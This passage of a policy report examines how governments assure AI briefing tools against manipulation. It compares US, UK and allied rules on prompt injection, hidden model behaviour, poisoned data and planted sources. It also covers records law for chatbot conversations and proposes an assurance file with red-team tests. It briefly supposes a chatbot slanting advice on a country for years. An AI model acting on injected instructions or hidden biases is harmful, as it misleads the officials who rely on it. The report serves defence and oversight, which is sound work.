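Section 1512 of America's 2026 defence act gave the Defense Department 180 days, until June 2026, to produce a department-wide policy on AI security. It names model tampering, prompt injection and supply-chain attacks among the threats to cover, and is the clearest American requirement on prompt injection. American diplomats could not rely on it because it applies only to the Defense Department, though a foreign ministry could copy it.

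NIST has proposed "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI. Its August 2025 concept paper described five, including one for organisations that use a language-model assistant and others for agents working alone or in groups. An overlay binds an agency only when the agency, or someone with authority over it, adopts it. A buyer should therefore ask which overlays NIST has completed and which the supplier has applied.

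Outside audits of AI companies may eventually provide better evidence about suppliers. Under a voluntary accord with the White House signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A ministry could ask to see the part of an audit that covers who can change a model or its system prompt, but a company-wide audit is unlikely to show how a particular briefing tool handles a particular public inbox.

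### Britain, the allies and two other governments

Britain relies more on guidance. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, including secure use and meaningful human control. Clark (2025), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that the playbook emphasises human validation for high-risk decisions and ways for users to report problems. Departments add their own checks. In Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*, the department says any outside AI tool must pass reviews of cyber security, data protection, information management and technology before use. The department uses AI to analyse large documents and draft reports, so a hostile document could affect its work, a risk that only the cyber security review would naturally cover.

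Britain's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary but more detailed. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers and operators should assess AI-specific threats, document their data, models and prompts, test the system before release, and monitor its behaviour. They should also treat a major update as a new version and test it again. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223. A ministry can bind its supplier to the standard by contract, and should then ask for the test results as well as a statement of compliance.

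Security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They recommend tracking where data came from, signing it cryptographically and checking it for later changes. These measures help against poisoned training data, including data altered by attackers who buy expired web domains. They help less against planted sources, because a signature on the false withdrawal story would prove only who published it. An earlier joint guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), recommends protecting the running system by verifying model files, restricting access and keeping logs. Government agencies are not required to follow either guide.

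Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment and to apply stronger safeguards, such as peer review, to systems with greater potential effects. But the directive covers administrative decisions about people and organisations that deal with the government, so it does not apply to a briefing about a foreign army. Australia's policy on AI in government is broader. Its second version, which took effect in December 2025, requires departments to name someone accountable for each use it covers and to keep an internal register of those uses. It would apply to a foreign ministry, but it excludes the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, which produce much of what a foreign minister reads.

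### How the rules compare

The table shows how far the main rules address each of the five points of entry. "Yes" means the rule requires or recommends a measure aimed at the problem. "Partly" means a general or optional measure might catch it.

| Rule | Hidden model behaviour | Supplier changes | Injected instructions | Planted sources | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, high-impact uses | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
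| M-26-04 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| FedRAMP | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| ISOO notice | No | No | No | No | No |
| US defence act, section 1512 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK *AI Playbook* | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| *AI Data Security* | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Official requirements are weakest on planted sources, because a false article on a public website breaks no security rule. The best official defence is ICD 206, the US intelligence directive on sourcing, which predates these tools. M-25-21 and the *AI Playbook* deal most directly with over-reliance, but both were designed largely for decisions about the public. To cover all five points, a ministry has to combine a security standard with a sourcing standard and add its own tests of readers.

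### Keeping the evidence

The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026) explains when US agencies must keep AI prompts and answers. Agencies have to consider whether officials relied on the material in a decision, circulated it or saved it in an agency system, because using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An AI meeting summary shared with colleagues is likely to be a record, but research answers that nobody uses are not.

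If the ministry were an American agency, the desk officer's question and the tool's draft would probably count as records, because the tool saves them and the officer uses them in a briefing. But the National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An agency could reasonably treat the question and first draft as intermediary and delete both when the head of department approves the briefing.

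Such a deletion would prevent an investigation like the one into the freight paper. The guidance does not automatically protect the tool's log either. An audit trail inside an AI system becomes a record if the agency captures it for an investigation, but not just because the agency retains it. The useful entries may be gone by the time the agency captures them. A ministry should therefore set a separate security retention period for its logs. One year would match the ICD 206 rule for web sources.

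A government also needs to know which tools it has. In Britain, an MP asked whether the technology department keeps, or plans to keep, a register of AI systems across government. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied on 13 February by pointing to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which departments use to publish information about tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, had told MPs that compliance had been compulsory since February 2024. Departments were still adding records two years after that date. In reply to another question, about how many AI tools were in live use, Murray said that departments were deploying "a growing number".

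The public repository is a poor substitute for a register of models because its entries describe tools, and some tools may have no entry. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, officials could search the published entries but could not be sure they had warned every department that used it. A short internal register listing each tool's name, supplier, exact model version and contact official would solve this. American agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but the intelligence agencies are exempt and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses.

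### The dispute over presidential records

White House documents come under a different law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes them public property. In their letter of 28 October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia argue that the Act covers prompts and answers when the president or his staff use a chatbot for official duties. They base this on the Act's definition of a presidential record, which includes material "created or received" by the president and his staff in the course of those duties. The argument fits the text well, since a president creates a prompt and receives an answer, and it does not depend on who owns the chatbot.

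Raskin and Garcia also asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They wanted to know how the White House retains AI material, which contracts it has with suppliers, how it detects breaches of its rules and whether any past incidents had raised concerns. The answers would help anyone investigating manipulation establish whether a trustworthy copy of a conversation exists.

Whether the White House must obey the Presidential Records Act is in dispute. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Act is unconstitutional, and the next day the White House counsel told staff they no longer had to comply. Historians and oversight groups sued. On 20 May, Judge John Bates held that the law is probably constitutional and ordered White House staff to follow it, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026). His order does not bind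 the president or the vice president.

The White House's guidance would not fill this gap. It covers only emails and text messages, according to Blackburn in *Former US archivists warn that Trump’s effort to ignore records law jeopardizes...*, so it appears to leave out chatbot conversations. The administration says it is preserving the "lion's share" of records because it keeps work done on White House phones. Conversations on personal or visitors' phones could still be lost.

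The Justice Department appealed. Hallas (2026) reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* that judges at the October hearing had sharply questioned the argument that a president owns his records. No ruling had been reported by early December. Six former archivists told the court that incoming national security advisers request preserved records more often than anyone else. A new adviser who could read a predecessor's prompts might notice that a chatbot had given slanted advice on one country for years.

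### A leader outside the rules

Suppose a head of government asks a private chatbot whether to go ahead with border talks, as Trump reportedly asked Grok about Venezuela. The leader has no contract requiring the supplier to give notice of changes, no desk officer checks the answer, and the government gets no log of the exchange. In the United States, OMB memorandum M-25-21 covers White House offices because it counts the Executive Office of the President as an agency. But OMB works for the president, who can have it change or withdraw the memorandum.

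Even recovering the conversation may be difficult. Under the National Archives' guidance for agencies, the government has not necessarily "received" information that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic passively retains. The supplier, whose conduct an investigator would need to examine, may then hold the only complete copy.

Staff can reduce the risk even if they can't stop the leader from using a private account. The simplest step is to put a government account with the same model on the leader's phone. If it is as quick as the private account, the leader loses nothing by using it, and the government gets a log and a dated model version.

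An aide who is present can also write down the question, the answer, the product used and the time, and file the note that day. In Washington, the note would be the aide's own official record, so Bates's order should cover it even though the order does not bind the president. The note would be less reliable than the original text, but much better than a memory of the conversation six months later.

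The most important protection is to check the chatbot's answer before the leader acts on it. A leader needs other people to cancel talks or launch an operation, and those people can ask what the decision is based on. The leader's office should send the same question to the relevant desk without revealing the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot predicted a withdrawal but the desk reports construction of concrete foundations, somebody has to resolve the difference before the leader issues an irreversible order. If the leader refuses all of these measures, staff will be unable to say whether anyone has manipulated the advice, and they should tell the leader so in writing.

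### A minimum assurance file

No rule described above would give the foreign minister direct evidence that the border briefing resists manipulation, so the ministry should assemble its own. An assurance file lists what the ministry claims about the tool and lets someone else inspect the proof. For the border briefing, the minimum would be:

| Claim | Evidence | Who checks it | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
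| The model shows no unexplained favour towards listed countries and companies | Provenance records; results of swapping names such as Varden | Cleared outside evaluator | With each new model, or after a year |
| Nobody can change the prompt, search or software unnoticed | Parts list, the ministry's master prompt, change notices, weekly reference answers | Security staff who do not run the tool | After each change, or three months |
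| A hostile document shifts readers' decisions by less than an agreed limit | Paired briefing test with adaptive attacks | Outside red team | After a change to the model or filters, or six months |
| The draft counts a repeated story once | Twenty past items with every claim traced by hand | Analyst from another desk | After three months |
| Reviewers catch false drafts on the border | Share of inserted errors they found, and how long they took | Official responsible for analytic standards | After six months |
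| Staff can reconstruct any briefing | A timed drill using a briefing chosen at random | Records officer | After three months |
| The ministry can work without the tool | The latest briefing written by hand | Head of department | After one month |

The expiry periods are matters of judgement, and a ministry under frequent attack should shorten them. When a claim expires, the ministry should stop using the tool for any task that depended on that claim. If the paired test is out of date, for example, the tool may still find and quote passages but may not draft a conclusion about the troops. A named official signs the file, as M-25-21 requires for high-impact uses, and the minister receives a one-page summary that lists any claim that has failed or expired.

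Each claim needs a limit that the ministry sets before it sees the result. Suppose the head of department decides that a hostile document may shift readers' choices by at most five percentage points. The invented test in the previous section, which found a shift of 15 points, would clearly fail. But a test of the same size could not have supported the claim even if it had found no shift at all. With 400 readings of each kind and 22% of readers choosing the attacker's preferred decision in both groups, the 95% margin of error would be:

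1.96 × √(2 × 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points

The true shift could then exceed the five-point limit. To reduce the margin of error to five points, the ministry would need about 530 readings of each kind, and more if readings of the same item tend to agree. Without this calculation, a supplier could present a reassuring result from a small test as proof.

### The cost in speed

One objection is that such a file slows adoption and drives staff to unapproved tools. A desk officer on a deadline will not wait a year for an approved assistant when a better one is already on their phone. That chatbot has none of the ministry's safeguards, so a strict approval process could leave the minister with worse protection than a lax one. Suppliers also replace models so often that a slow ministry may finish testing one just before the supplier withdraws it. Vought orders American agencies to remove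 "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" partly for speed.

The file would take less work than this suggests. At two minutes an item, 1,060 readings take about 35 hours. If two red-teamers also spend two weeks each preparing attacks, the whole test takes about 185 hours. Repeating it every six months would take about 370 hours a year, less than a quarter of one officer's working year, not counting the supplier's charges. Supporting the other claims would add work, but most of their evidence comes from checks the ministry should already be doing.

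The whole file does not have to be ready on the first day either. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum practices, and a ministry could make a similar exemption. The tool could summarise freight volumes from the first week while the red team prepares its attacks on the border item. Agencies can also start with narrow permissions. The National Archives' *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan* (2025) allows staff to use an approved assistant inside the agency's security boundary, but not with classified or sensitive data, and requires a person to review everything it produces.

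Ministries can share part of the work. M-25-21 directs agencies to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance. If the trade ministry uses the same model from the same supplier, it can adopt most of the evidence for the first two claims. It would still have to test its own documents, filters and readers, because an attack that fails against a foreign ministry's cable archive might succeed against a public consultation on tariffs.

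The objection remains strong when retesting a model takes longer than the notice the supplier gives before changing it. A ministry in that position should accept new models only once or twice a year, and pay to keep the old version running in the meantime. It should also find out which tasks its staff use private chatbots for. If officers use them because the approved tool cannot translate a neighbouring country's language, adding translation to that tool will probably improve security more than another warning about unapproved ones.
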